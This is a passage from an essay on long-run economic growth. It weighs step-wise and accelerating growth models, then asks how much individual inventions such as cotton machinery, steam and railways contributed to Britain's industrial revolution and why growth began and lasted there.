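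Roodman then used his model, which has no steps built in, to test whether the industrial revolution could be one of these lucky periods. Using only the data up to 1700, he generated possible paths to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. He repeated the exercise for 1870 and 1913, adding the intervening data each time, and actual output was again above the 90th percentile. One such result could easily be chance, but three in a row suggest to Roodman that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. These results are the best evidence for a step at that date.

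The model also does badly further back in time. When Roodman started it in 1 million BCE, it gave a 98% chance that humanity would never take off. He suspects that one set of constants cannot describe life both before and after the evolution of language.

### What the early figures can decide

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel concludes that a single change of pace around the industrial revolution fits the data at least as well as steady acceleration. He finds that the most reliable early estimates are weakly inconsistent with hyperbolic growth, and he thinks Kremer's model overstates innovation's role in premodern growth. When he estimated *B* from population figures up to 1700, the plausible range was about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes 0, so the figures do not rule out exponential growth.

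Roodman had tested how much errors in the old figures could affect his estimate of *B*. He raised all the figures by his error margins, with the oldest changing most, and then lowered them all in the same way. The estimate stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, so the result holds even if historians have consistently guessed too high or too low. The test does not address Garfinkel's worry that the figure for one date, such as the year 1, could be badly wrong while the figures for the dates around it are not.

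Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to trust, but he thought longer comparisons could still help. Suppose the economy grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the 10,000 years before. The usual population estimates show only a fiftyfold rise over that earlier period, from 4 million to around 200 million, and no likely error could explain so large a difference. But suppose the figure for the year 1 is too low, and the economy only doubled between then and 1500. Growth at that rate would give a hundredfold rise over the earlier period, and errors in the estimates could easily explain the difference between that and fiftyfold. The evidence that growth sped up within the farming era therefore depends heavily on the uncertain figure for the year 1.

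Christiano also objected that three steady modes poorly describe the centuries since 1500, when the data are better and growth kept rising. Hanson's formula accounts for this by spreading the change to industry over several centuries. But a step that takes four centuries looks much like an acceleration, and the low value of *a* lends considerable support to the view that growth sped up all along.

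Christiano thought the case for a step was stronger for farming. Total food is what people find plus what they grow. If the amount found stays about the same while the amount grown rises steadily, overall growth picks up sharply once grown food makes up much of the total. This is close to what Hanson's formula describes. Archaeologists have since found ways to look for that change directly.

### Growth before and after farming

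Archaeologists can estimate how fast past populations grew by radiocarbon dating charcoal, bones and other remains, because larger populations leave more of them. In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (2016), Zahid, Robinson and Kelly used 7,900 such dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. After correcting for the decay of older material, they found that the population grew by about 0.04% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, doubling roughly every 1,700 years. European populations that were farming or turning to farming grew at the same rate. Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming did not raise long-term growth, and that climate or human biology determined the growth rate everywhere.

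The American foragers' numbers grew about 130 times as fast as Hanson's hunting mode, without any farming. That pace cannot have lasted throughout the hunting era, because reaching a billion people in 1800 at that rate would mean starting with only a handful around 50,000 years ago. But if foragers in many places had reached that pace before farming began, most of the step that Hanson attributes to farming came earlier or had another cause.

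Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, offer a likely cause. Most foraging peoples studied by anthropologists grew by 1% to 2% a year. At such rates, 100 people would become billions in less than 2,000 years, so past foragers must have gone through repeated booms and crashes. Old tax records of the Sámi people in northern Norway and Finland show such cycles. Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a population with these cycles, drew 5,000 artificial radiocarbon dates from it and found that the dates showed only the long-term average. For foragers, that average depends on how much food the environment provides. The 0.04% may therefore reflect land that became more productive as the ice age ended. If so, it reveals little about how foragers grew during the two million years before.

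Other evidence does show faster population growth after farming began. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) compared radiocarbon dates with the proportion of young skeletons in cemeteries, which rises when women have more children. Both pointed to faster growth. On the Japanese island of Kyushu, population growth shifted considerably about 100 years after the first signs of rice farming, according to *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*.

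These results are consistent with those of Zahid and colleagues if the faster growth was temporary. *A model of long-term population growth*, a study of central west Argentina, describes the usual view that births and deaths returned towards balance within a few centuries of farming's arrival. Each region's population would then have jumped to a higher level with no lasting rise in its growth rate, as in the earlier example of the better plough. As farming spread, these successive regional jumps would have looked like steady growth in the world total. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* adds that farming's explosive potential is hard to detect before the middle of the past 12,000 years, which leaves open the possibility of a lasting speed-up later.

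*Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (Lima, Gayo and colleagues, 2024) offers support for continuous acceleration. Radiocarbon dates from eight regions showed that growth rates rose with population during expansions, as they did in industrialising countries. But the expansions came in waves, with growth speeding up and then slowing, and the main shifts happened at very different times: about 10,400 years ago in the Middle East, 6,400 in Europe and 2,300 in Australia, where people did not farm. Because the study looked only at periods when populations were expanding, it supports Kremer's feedback loop within a surge but doesn't show that each surge was faster than the one before.

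Hanson now describes the change to farming as gradual, though in his earlier paper he found a sharp change, with *a* at 2.4. In *Testing My Growth Model* he writes that growth should have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago, and he cites a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of much later sites. But we would also expect village life to have early roots if growth had sped up all along, so the settlement does little to show which view is right.

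### How the forecasts have done

In the growth-mode paper's formula, industry's component overtakes the old economy's in 2020. Nothing visible should happen then, but the formula implies that the world economy was growing about 5% a year in 2000, rising to 5.7% in 2020. At those rates, world output would have grown 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but by Roodman's figures it only doubled. The comparison is slightly unfair, because De Long's series includes an allowance for better and more varied goods, worth about 0.7% a year. Adding that allowance to Roodman's figures raises the growth in output to about 2.3-fold, which is still well short of 2.7-fold.

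The gap has not closed since then. World output fell by about 3% in 2020, during the pandemic, rebounded by about 6% in 2021 and then returned to growth of a little over 3% a year. The allowance for quality raises that to about 4%, while the formula gives growth near 6% and still rising.

A later crossover would fit the slow years since 2000 better, and the date was always uncertain. When Hanson refitted the model using only data up to 1900, the crossover moved to about 2060, while industry's doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years. That version forecast 22-fold growth for the twentieth century, but actual growth was 37-fold. The slow years therefore count against the 2020 date more than against the idea of modes. But if a few decades of slow growth can postpone the date, it will take a very long time to prove the model wrong.

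Continuous acceleration doesn't fit the evidence any better. Roodman's account for Open Philanthropy shows that growth since 1990 has been slower than his model predicts. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047. AI Impacts notes that the acceleration has reversed over the last half-century. Falling birth rates should cause such a reversal if a growing population drove the acceleration, as Kremer thought.

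Hanson assumed that the next mode would outpace industry by about as much as earlier modes had outpaced the ones before them, which gave doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. In one illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. His simpler model, which adds four exponentials, gave doubling times from about 18 days to four years. He had earlier suggested one month to four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a message to an email list. The possible starting dates for the new mode ranged from some that had already passed when he published them to 2162.

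The two-week figure is precise because three ratios happen to be similar. One of them compares the growth of the hunting economy with that of animal brains, the largest of which doubled in size about every 34 million years. Hanson admits that brain size is not directly comparable with output, and without that ratio only two remain. If the next ratio comes from the same distribution as the past ones, as he assumes, it has an even chance of falling outside the range of three past ratios, and a two-in-three chance with only two. The calculation also doesn't limit how far outside the range it might fall. *A note on historical economic growth* likewise finds no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a pattern, and treats Hanson's extrapolation as only a best guess.

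The past transitions do support the weaker claim that today's growth rate is not obviously an upper limit, since world growth has become more than a hundred times faster before. This holds whether growth sped up in steps or gradually, and Roodman points out that the two views have similar implications for the future. If each of Hanson's modes gave way to one a hundred times faster after a similar number of doublings, each mode would be shorter than the last, and the series of steps would also reach infinity in a finite time.

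## How much of the industrial revolution came from any one invention?

The best evidence for a step in world growth comes from the nineteenth century, and the faster growth began in Britain. If one invention caused it, whoever controlled that invention might have had the kind of easier route that Hanson thinks a lone winner would need, but nobody could have kept the growth to themselves if it came from many inventions controlled by different people. Economic historians have tried to find out which was the case by measuring how fast Britain grew and how much each new technology added.

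### How suddenly Britain sped up

In 1960 the economist W. W. Rostow described a British "take-off", a couple of decades at the end of the eighteenth century in which growth rose sharply and stayed high. Deane and Cole (1962) seemed to support this with data in *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959*. They estimated national income in a few benchmark years and used a price index to remove inflation. Charles Feinstein drew on their figures in 1981 and found that the growth rate had more than doubled around 1800.

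Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised this picture in the 1980s. Deane and Cole's price index did not suit the economy as a whole, and early measures of industrial output gave far too much weight to fast-growing cotton. To use invented numbers, if cotton is a tenth of industry and grows by 6% a year while the rest grows by 1%, total output grows by 1.5%, but an index that treats cotton as three-tenths of industry gives 2.5%. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues have since rebuilt the series for the economy by adding up the output of its different parts. *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) compares the three generations of estimates.

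| Growth per year | 1760–1800 | 1800–1830 | 1830–1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output: Feinstein, from Deane and Cole | 1.1% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Output: Crafts and Harley | 1.0% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Output: newest figures | 1.2% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Productivity: Feinstein | 0.32% | 1.45% | 1.01% |
| Productivity: Crafts and Harley | 0.22% | 0.54% | 0.83% |
| Productivity: newest figures | 0.29% | 0.37% | 0.71% |

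In the oldest estimates, the doubling time of British output fell from about 64 years to 26 around 1800. In the newest, it fell from 58 years to 44, and then to 30 after 1830. Much of this growth came from having more workers. Output per worker rose by only 0.2% a year before 1800, 0.3% between 1800 and 1830, and 1.1% a year over the next thirty years. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, measures output per hour worked instead. He finds that its fastest growth before the First World War was between 1856 and 1873, long after the period Rostow had in mind, at about 2.1% a year.

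Two other economists, Antràs and Voth, checked the lower figures by measuring productivity from wages, profits and rents instead of output. This works because when an economy gets more from the same inputs, somebody's real income must rise. Their results broadly agree with those of Crafts and Harley.

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) studies England from 1250 onward, relying mainly on data on real wages and population. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the population, and wages rose because each remaining worker had more land to work with. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630, both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. This suggests that productivity had not grown, since higher productivity would have raised wages at the same population. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together for the first time.

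Bouscasse and colleagues estimate from the size of that shift that productivity did not grow before 1600, grew by about 2% a decade (roughly 0.2% a year) from 1600 to 1800, and grew by 5% a decade (roughly 0.5% a year) from 1810 to 1860. The starting date is uncertain, and they give a 60% chance that growth began before 1640. Productivity had probably been rising for more than a century when James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, so none of the famous inventions of the industrial revolution can have started the rise.

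Growth was gradual, but it broke sharply with the past in one respect. Britain's population was growing fast, which in earlier centuries would have reduced output per worker, but output per worker rose instead. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, regards this as the great achievement of the period and attributes nearly all of the rise to new technology.

### How growth accounting works

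Economists use growth accounting to divide growth among its sources. They weight the growth of each input, such as labour or machinery, by its share of national income, and count the rest of total growth as a gain in productivity. By the newest figures, British capital grew by 1.6% a year between 1800 and 1830 and, with a weight of 0.35, added 0.56 percentage points to growth. Labour grew by 1.3% with a weight of 0.5 and added 0.65 points, and new farmland added 0.02. Total growth was 1.6%, which leaves 0.37 points for productivity. This remainder includes better organisation and errors in the data as well as new technology.

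An industry's contribution to national productivity growth is roughly its share of output multiplied by its own productivity gain. The exact weight is its sales divided by national income. Suppose an industry with 2% of output improves by 10% a year, while everything else improves by 0.3%. The industry adds 0.2 points to national productivity growth, and the rest of the economy adds about 0.3. The industry supplies only about 40% of the total, even though it improves more than thirty times as fast as everything else. To add a full point, it would have to grow to a tenth of the economy while still improving by 10% a year.

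Cotton contributed more to Britain's productivity growth than any other industry. Its productivity rose by 1.9% a year between 1780 and 1860, and Crafts and Woltjer estimate that it supplied 26% of national productivity growth. National productivity grew by only 0.51% a year, so cotton contributed about 0.13 percentage points. Together, cotton and other modernised industries, including wool, iron, canals, railways and shipping, made up 29% of the economy and supplied 65% of the growth. Productivity rose by about 0.3% a year in the rest of the economy, which included domestic service, where methods hardly changed.

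Growth was therefore concentrated in a few industries, but one industry's gains can come from many inventions. Cotton's came from the spinning jenny, the water frame, the mule and the power loom, along with many small improvements to each, and from the American cotton gin, which helped supply the raw material. Even if the mule had produced half of cotton's gains, it would have added less than 0.07 percentage points a year to national growth.

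### Steam and railways

Steam looks like a better candidate because so many industries could use it, which makes it what economists call a general-purpose technology. In *Steam as a general purpose technology*, Crafts (2004) estimated steam's contribution to growth with a method that others had developed for computers. He added the growth in output per worker from having more steam engines to the growth from steam power getting cheaper. Crafts and Woltjer give his results beside similar estimates for two later technologies.

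| Technology | Period | Points added per year to growth in output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, including railways (Britain) | 1760–1830 | 0.014 |
| | 1830–1870 | 0.30 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Electricity (United States) | 1899–1919 | 0.10 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.14, or 0.37 with gains in other industries |
| | 1929–1941 | 0.20 |
| Computers and communications (United States) | 1974–1995 | 0.77 |
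| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 |

Steam raised British output per worker by a total of about 1% over the seventy years before 1830, because there were too few engines to do more. When Watt's patent expired in 1800, Britain had about 35,000 horsepower of steam and 120,000 of water power, and steam did not match water power until 1830. G. N. von Tunzelmann calculated that national income in 1800 would have been about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine. Steam contributed much more after 1830, accounting for roughly a quarter of the growth in output per worker over the next few decades.

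Most of that later contribution came from railways. In an earlier version of the steam paper, Crafts (2003) credits them with 0.26 points a year between 1850 and 1870, compared with 0.12 for engines in mines and factories. Railways are also the subject of the best-known attempt to estimate what a country would have lost without a particular invention.

In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how much more it would have cost to send a year's worth of American railway freight by other means, mainly by water. If railways carry 100 million tons at $2 a ton and boats would charge $3, this "social saving" is $100 million. Fogel concluded that the saving in 1890 was less than 5% of national income. G. R. Hawke's similar calculation for England and Wales in 1850 gave £9.7 million, just under 2% of British output and less than the economy gained in a single year of growth.

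Fogel's method overstates the loss from having no railways in one way, because people would have sent fewer goods instead of paying boats to carry everything. It may understate the loss in other ways. Canals might have charged more if they had also had to carry the railways' traffic. Crafts points out in his 2002 paper that the saving in transport costs equals the whole gain in national income only if the rest of the economy is perfectly competitive. That assumption leaves out some gains, such as when a factory cuts its costs by growing larger once it can sell to distant towns. Hawke looked for such wider effects in Britain and judged them unimportant because canals already served the main industrial areas. His conclusion may not apply to the American interior, where many farms were far from navigable water.

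Fogel also assumed that investors would have earned the same return on their money elsewhere, so he counted only the saving in transport costs. Crafts's growth accounting also includes the capital invested in railways, which makes up nearly half of their 0.26 points. His figure measures what railways contributed, while Fogel's measures how much more they contributed than the alternatives would have. Fogel's measure is closer to what matters for a lone actor, whose advantage depends on how much worse everyone else's methods are.

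### Why the effect came so late

Steam did not have a large effect on British productivity until about eighty years after Watt's engine. For most of that time, engines burned too much coal to be worth using in many places. To do the same work, Thomas Newcomen's engines burned 30 pounds of coal, Watt's burned 12.5, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century burned 5, and engines of the early twentieth century burned 2. Cornish tin mines used high-pressure engines early because coal there was expensive, but these engines did not pay in textile mills until engineers developed a better boiler in the 1840s. In a typical Lancashire mill, the annual cost of a horsepower of steam was £20.40 in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £8 by 1870.

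This delay left little chance for any one person or firm to keep the profits from steam to themselves. Watt's patent had expired half a century before steam began to have much effect on the economy, and other people made the improvements that led to that effect.

The economist Paul David found a shorter delay, of about forty years, in the electrification of American factories. The first commercial power stations opened in the 1880s, but the largest gains came in the 1920s. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Replacing the engine with an electric motor saved little as long as the shafts remained. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines to suit the work, move materials more easily and put up lighter, single-storey buildings, but owners had little reason to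 rebuild quickly while their old factories still worked.

Part of the delay also arises because a new technology starts with a tiny share of the economy. But computers overcame this much sooner than steam did. The microchip appeared in 1959, and from 1974 to 1995 computing and communications already added more than twice as much to yearly growth as steam ever had. Crafts estimates that just under 0.2 points of the difference may come from better measurement of computer prices. The rest probably reflects how quickly computing got cheaper, since steam power never got cheaper at a comparable rate. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but they show that steam's slow start is a poor guide to how long a later technology will take.

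### Did some inventions make others possible?

Growth accounting may understate the contribution of an invention that other inventions depended on. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Industrial Revolution* (2018) describes one such chain. Coal mines needed steam engines to pump out water, the engines needed accurately bored cylinders, the boring machines needed iron parts, and iron was plentiful because ironmakers had learned to use coke, which is made from coal. If an invention adds 0.1 points in its own industry and makes possible another 0.5 points elsewhere, growth accounting attributes the 0.5 to the other industries. Deane and Cole themselves suspected that national income totals could hide the factors that mattered most. The economic historian Mokyr argues that lower growth figures are no reason to give up the idea of an industrial revolution, an idea that predates its association with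 economic growth by decades.

An economy that gets its energy from firewood, animals and human muscle needs more land to produce more energy, and land is limited. Coal removed that limit. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity grew by 16% a decade after 1810 if land stayed as important as before, but by only 5% if its importance fell, as the slow rise in rents suggests it did. Much of the apparent leap in productivity thus came from removing the limit that land had placed on energy.

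But it is hard to credit this to the steam engine alone. Coal already supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales in 1700, before Newcomen built his engine. By 1800 it supplied almost four-fifths, but Britain had only 35,000 horsepower of steam, so most of the coal must have gone to heating homes, furnaces and workshops. If any single invention deserves much more credit than it gets in the accounts, it may be the pump that kept deep mines dry, because every other use of coal depended on miners being able to reach it.

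In other industries, the order of events is evidence against a large role for steam before about 1850. Von Tunzelmann found that all the major advances in textile machinery in this period were originally designed for other sources of power. The case for steam is stronger after that. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, delivered power more evenly and used less fuel, and some economists think it let manufacturers build larger factories and cluster in cities.

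Trade records can be used to test how widely the improvements spread. If only a few British industries had improved, Britain should have exported their products and imported other manufactures. Temin (1997), in *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, found that Britain exported many other manufactures too, and concluded that improvement had been broad. Harley and Crafts replied that Britain had to export whatever it could to pay for the imported food its growing population needed. Even if improvement was broad, that would not show that one invention caused it.

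A more direct test compares industries that adopted a technology at different speeds. David did this for electricity and found that productivity growth sped up most in the American industries that added electric motors fastest. The higher figure for the 1920s in the table above, 0.37 points instead of 0.14, comes from his result. The comparison isn't conclusive, because well-run industries may have bought more motors and also improved for other reasons, and economists have no agreed way to measure a technology's indirect gains. For British cotton, *Reassessing Productivity and Technological Change in British Cotton Spinning* uses the accounts of fourteen firms to measure output per worker on each successive type of machine, which could help separate one invention's contribution from another's.

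Nobody has a comparable estimate for steam, but the electricity figures allow a rough guess. If indirect gains multiplied steam's contribution as much as they multiplied electricity's in the 1920s, it would be about 0.04 points a year before 1830, which is still small, and about 0.8 points after 1830, which is most of the growth in output per worker at the time.

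## Why did the industrial revolution begin in Britain, and why did it last?

An account of the industrial revolution has to explain why so many inventions came into use in one country within a few decades, and why people kept improving their methods after the first machines had spread. A list of inventions explains neither. Historians often answer both questions together, but a cause that fits one may not fit the other. Cheap coal could explain why steam engines first paid for themselves in Britain, but it less easily explains two centuries of continued invention. Why growth lasted needs its own explanation, because several earlier economies had sped up and then stalled.

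### Earlier bursts that faded

*Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (Goldstone, 2002) uses "efflorescences" for spurts in which population, living standards and technology all rise together. One of the best documented took place in Holland, the richest province of the Dutch Republic. Holland's population rose by 37% and its income per person by about 56% from the 1540s to the 1590s, according to *Dating the Great Divergence* (Goldstone, 2021). Total output therefore more than doubled in fifty years, growing by about 1.5% a year, close to Britain's rate between 1800 and 1830. Better ships, commercial farming, land drainage and energy from peat and wind all contributed, as did the wars that ruined the rival port of Antwerp.

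Then income per person stopped growing. Total output rose until the 1640s, but only about as fast as the population. The average Hollander was only 4% richer in the first years of the nineteenth century than in the 1590s.

China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) had a larger burst of growth, with advances in rice growing, water transport and finance. By the estimates Goldstone uses, 50 million Chinese people in 1020 had an average income within 10% of what 5 million Britons had in 1650. Incomes later fell and recovered as dynasties changed. Some 700 years after the Song peak, China had three times as many people at about the same income. Such distant comparisons are very rough, as Goldstone admits, but an error of 20 or 30% would not mean that incomes had grown steadily.

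Goldstone thinks these bursts ended because no change as large followed once the new methods had spread, and population growth then used up any further increase in output. In Holland, services grew from 48% of output in the 1540s to 65% in the 1560s, and were still about 60% two centuries later. This one-time shift produced a jump in the level of output, as the better plough did in the earlier example.

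England also had a burst of growth between 1650 and 1700, when its exporters did well with lighter woollen mixtures called "new draperies". Industrial output per person rose by 73% in those fifty years, but by less than 9% in the next fifty. Goldstone concludes that Britain made no clear break with the old pattern until about 1800. Other historians see a single slow rise from the seventeenth century onwards. They can point out that even at his low estimate of 0.2% a year after 1750, income grew while the population was growing by nearly 0.8% a year. But someone in 1750 who had studied Holland could reasonably have expected Britain to stall too.

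### Did high wages and cheap coal make machines pay?

The economic historian Robert Allen argued in 2009 that British prices triggered the industrial revolution. In Crafts's (2010) summary of the argument, British labour was expensive by international standards, while capital was cheap and energy was very cheap. Turning a rough idea into a working machine took years of costly development, which investors would fund only if the machine would be profitable to use and the market was large enough to repay them.

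Suppose a machine costs 300 pence a year to own and run, and saves 50 days of work. It is worth buying where workers earn 8 pence a day, because it saves 400 pence in wages, but not where they earn 5 pence, because it saves only 250. Inventors in the low-wage country therefore have no reason to develop it. If later improvements cut the machine's cost to 200 pence, it becomes worth buying in both countries. Allen's mechanism can therefore explain both why mechanisation began in Britain and why British employers would not be the only ones to benefit for long.

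The dispute over this account is mainly about what hand spinners earned, because the spinning machines saved their labour. Allen assumed that a hardworking young spinner could make about a pound of yarn a day and earn 8 pence. Allen (2015) argued in *The high wage economy and the industrial revolution* that a rise in women's wages around 1700 had made spinning machinery much more profitable. For *Spinning the industrial revolution*, Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider collected evidence on spinners from the late sixteenth to the early nineteenth century. They found that spinning was badly paid and that wages did not rise substantially before the spinning jenny and the water frame appeared.

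Allen replied that Humphries and Schneider's figures on spinners' daily output came mainly from schools and charities, which chose people because they were unproductive. Humphries and Schneider answered that nobody knows how many spinners would have counted as hardworking, and noted that Allen had dropped an earlier claim that daily earnings reached 12 pence in 1770–74. *Wages at the wheel* used their enlarged set of wage records and again found that spinners earned little, even compared with other women workers.

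High wages may not have been the motive in any case. The Economic History Society's *Spinning little stories* presents the historian John Styles's view that neither wages nor coal played a part in the invention of the jenny. Styles thinks Richard Arkwright's water frame mattered more, and he traces it to a long history of using expensive machinery to solve problems of quality and supply in luxury textiles. So the wage argument is weakest for cotton, the industry that contributed most to productivity growth. Allen's argument about coal is stronger, because early steam engines burned so much fuel that few people outside a coalfield would have found them worth improving.

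### Why some English counties and not others

If expensive labour encouraged mechanisation, employers in the parts of England with the highest wages should have been keen to adopt machines. In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020) tested this and several other explanations by looking for features of England's 41 counties that predicted the share of men working in textiles in 1831 and 1851.

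They took farm labourers' wages from the 1760s. To measure skills, they used the 1851 census, which records age, occupation and birthplace. Most men aged 60 or over had begun their apprenticeships around the 1790s, so the proportion of those born in a county who were mechanics and toolmakers is a rough guide to that county's skills at the time. They also calculated how close each county was to large and prosperous markets.

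Skills, wages and access to markets explained about 70% of the variation between counties in the share of men working in textiles in 1831. Between two otherwise similar counties, the one with 10% more mechanics would have an estimated share about 21% higher, while 10% higher wages would make the share about 44% lower. Literacy, the number of banks, water power and distance from coal added very little to the explanation.

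Kelly and colleagues attribute the result to poor soil. Where farming paid badly, wages were low, and better roads, rivers and canals let people buy food from elsewhere and specialise in manufacturing. Much of this work, such as nail-making, taught few useful skills, but watchmaking, iron founding and toolmaking trained people who could also build machines. One mill's insurance policy from 1799 covers £950 of machinery, which it calls "clockmaker's work". Gloucestershire, which dominated the English woollen industry in the mid-eighteenth century, had few mechanics and lost that position to West Yorkshire, which had many.

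To check whether the mills had created the mechanics rather than the other way round, Kelly and colleagues used the fees that watchmakers charged their apprentices between 1750 and 1780, before most of the mills existed. Fees tended to be low where many skilled masters competed for apprentices. When the researchers used these fees to predict each county's skills, the estimated effect of skills on textile employment rose by about half, though it also became much less certain. They also looked at shoemaking, woodworking and other trades whose methods had barely changed. Mechanical skills did not predict where those trades were located, which fits the idea that skills mattered because of the new machines.

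Coal still had an indirect role, because it provided cheap heat for metalworking, and counties near a coalfield had more mechanics. Metal production itself depended heavily on being near coal but not on the number of mechanics. The finding that coal had little effect therefore applies only to textiles, and only after allowing for skills.

The measure of skills is the weakest part of the test. *The Last Crusade*, a critical online post, objects that good eighteenth-century figures don't exist, so Kelly and colleagues had to infer them from data on old men in 1851. Those men had lived through the whole industrial revolution, and some may have become mechanics because of it. The numbers of watchmakers and gunsmiths, whose trades feature heavily in the historical account, did little to predict textile employment. Kelly and colleagues reply that such men often moved into machine building. *The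 Wheels of Change* (2022) makes a similar case for millwrights, the craftsmen who built waterwheels and gearing. Its evidence is better timed, because it counts their apprentices in tax registers from 1710 to 1750.

Comparing counties also cannot settle why Britain was ahead of France, because low-wage Lancashire could still have paid more than Normandy, as Allen's argument requires. But Kelly and colleagues note that English workers were more productive, so their higher wages did not make their labour more expensive, and that highly skilled workers were considerably cheaper in England than in France. From the mid-eighteenth century, British artisans went to France for better pay. French inventors had ideas as good as anyone's. Jacques de Vaucanson, for example, built an advanced lathe around 1750, about forty years before similar British and American machines, but French workshops did not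 develop it further.

### Science and craft feeding each other

A good supply of mechanics may explain why machines spread in Lancashire, but India and China had superb craftsmen for centuries without an industrial revolution. Joel Mokyr explains lasting growth by distinguishing propositional knowledge, which is knowing why something works, from prescriptive knowledge, which is knowing how to make it work. For most of history, according to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), inventors knew how to make things work but not why. They could not tell which improvements were possible, so some wasted years on perpetual motion or on turning other metals into gold.

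In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) argues that scientific and technical knowledge came to improve each other. In 1643 Evangelista Torricelli discovered that the atmosphere has pressure. Otto von Guericke then built a vacuum pump, and work on vacuums led to Denis Papin's model steam engine of 1707. Technology also helped science. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister made a microscope lens that removed much of the blur and false colour, which let biologists see bacteria clearly enough to study how they cause disease.

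Sources of growth other than knowledge run into diminishing returns. A country gains a great deal when it first opens up trade or reforms bad laws, but less from each further step, because it takes the best opportunities first. This fits Holland, where much of the growth came from trade and better organisation. Mokyr thinks that knowledge can avoid diminishing returns because each advance in science makes new inventions possible.

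Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics "for having identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress", according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They show how new technology can drive sustained growth* (2025). The other half went to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for a mathematical theory of growth in which new products replace old ones.

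This account is better at explaining why growth lasted than why it began in Britain. Torricelli was Italian, von Guericke German and Papin French. In *‘The Holy Land of Industrialism’*, Mokyr calls the industrial revolution ultimately a European phenomenon, led by Britain. He attributes Britain's lead to its artisans and its willingness to let new methods displace old ones.

Science also contributed little to the first cotton machines. A competent carpenter could build a spinning jenny. In the county test, the number of booksellers, a rough sign of an educated public, did not predict where textiles would grow. The feedback is easier to see in steam, steel, chemicals and electricity, which mattered more from the mid-nineteenth century. That timing fits an explanation of why growth continued. Clark (2012), in *Review Essay*, contrasts Mokyr's emphasis on ideas with explanations based on material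 conditions, and considers the timing, place and cause of the industrial revolution unsolved.

### Coal and colonies

The historian Kenneth Pomeranz gave one such material explanation in *The Great Divergence* (2000), arguing that around 1750 the Yangzi delta, the richest part of China, was about as prosperous and commercial as England. Both were running short of land, which had to supply food, fuel, fibre and building materials. Coal eased the shortage in Britain, where the mines were near skilled workers and waterways, while China's main deposits were far from the delta. The Americas then supplied Britain with sugar, timber and cotton, much of it grown by enslaved people. Pomeranz calculated that replacing Britain's American cotton in 1830 with wool would have taken about 23 million acres of pasture, more than all the country's crop and pasture land.

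Goldstone's figures give some support to the claim that Europe pulled ahead late. If the richest part of China had 1.75 times the average Chinese income, as he assumes, Britain in 1750 was still poorer than that area had been in 1020. But other researchers think Chinese incomes fell quickly after 1700, which would mean the gap opened before Britain had many steam engines or much American cotton.

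Pomeranz explains how Britain avoided a land shortage that might have ended its growth, but access to more land doesn't explain why machines were invented. Without spinning machinery, Britain could not have used nearly as much cotton as it did. Spain and Portugal had large American empires for two centuries before the industrial revolution but did not industrialise first. By 1830 most of Britain's cotton came from the United States, an independent country that would sell to anyone. Coal and colonies look more like conditions that let growth continue than causes of the inventions.

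### Parliament and property

Other economists give a political explanation. In 1989 Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the revolution of 1688, which gave Parliament control over taxes and borrowing, made the Crown's promises believable. A king who could not raise money or change the law on his own was less likely to seize property or refuse to repay loans. The government's debts rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on its loans fell from as much as 14% in the early 1690s to about 3% in the 1730s. On this view, safer property gave people more reason to invest in canals, mines and mills.

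The figures show that lenders trusted the government more, but they are weaker evidence about private investment. Gregory Clark later found that private returns on land and loans hardly changed after 1688, which suggests that English property was already secure. The Dutch Republic is also a problem for this argument, because its growth stopped even though it had representative assemblies, well-protected property and cheap credit.

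Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue more broadly in *Why Nations Fail* (2012) that growth lasts where political power is widely shared, because a narrow elite tends to block inventions that threaten its income or position. In earlier work with Simon Johnson, they found that European growth after 1500 was strongest in countries that traded across the Atlantic and whose monarchs were already fairly weak. They think trade enriched merchants, who then demanded further limits on royal power.

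Britain's treatment of people who lost out to machines fits this account. When textile workers attacked stocking frames, Parliament made breaking the frames punishable by death in 1812 instead of banning them. Power was not widely shared, since few of those workers could vote, but the law kept a threatened group from stopping the new methods. National institutions still cannot explain why Lancashire industrialised and Gloucestershire did not, because both had the same Parliament. Those institutions may have removed an obstacle to growth without supplying the skills and ideas behind it.

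### Galor's threshold

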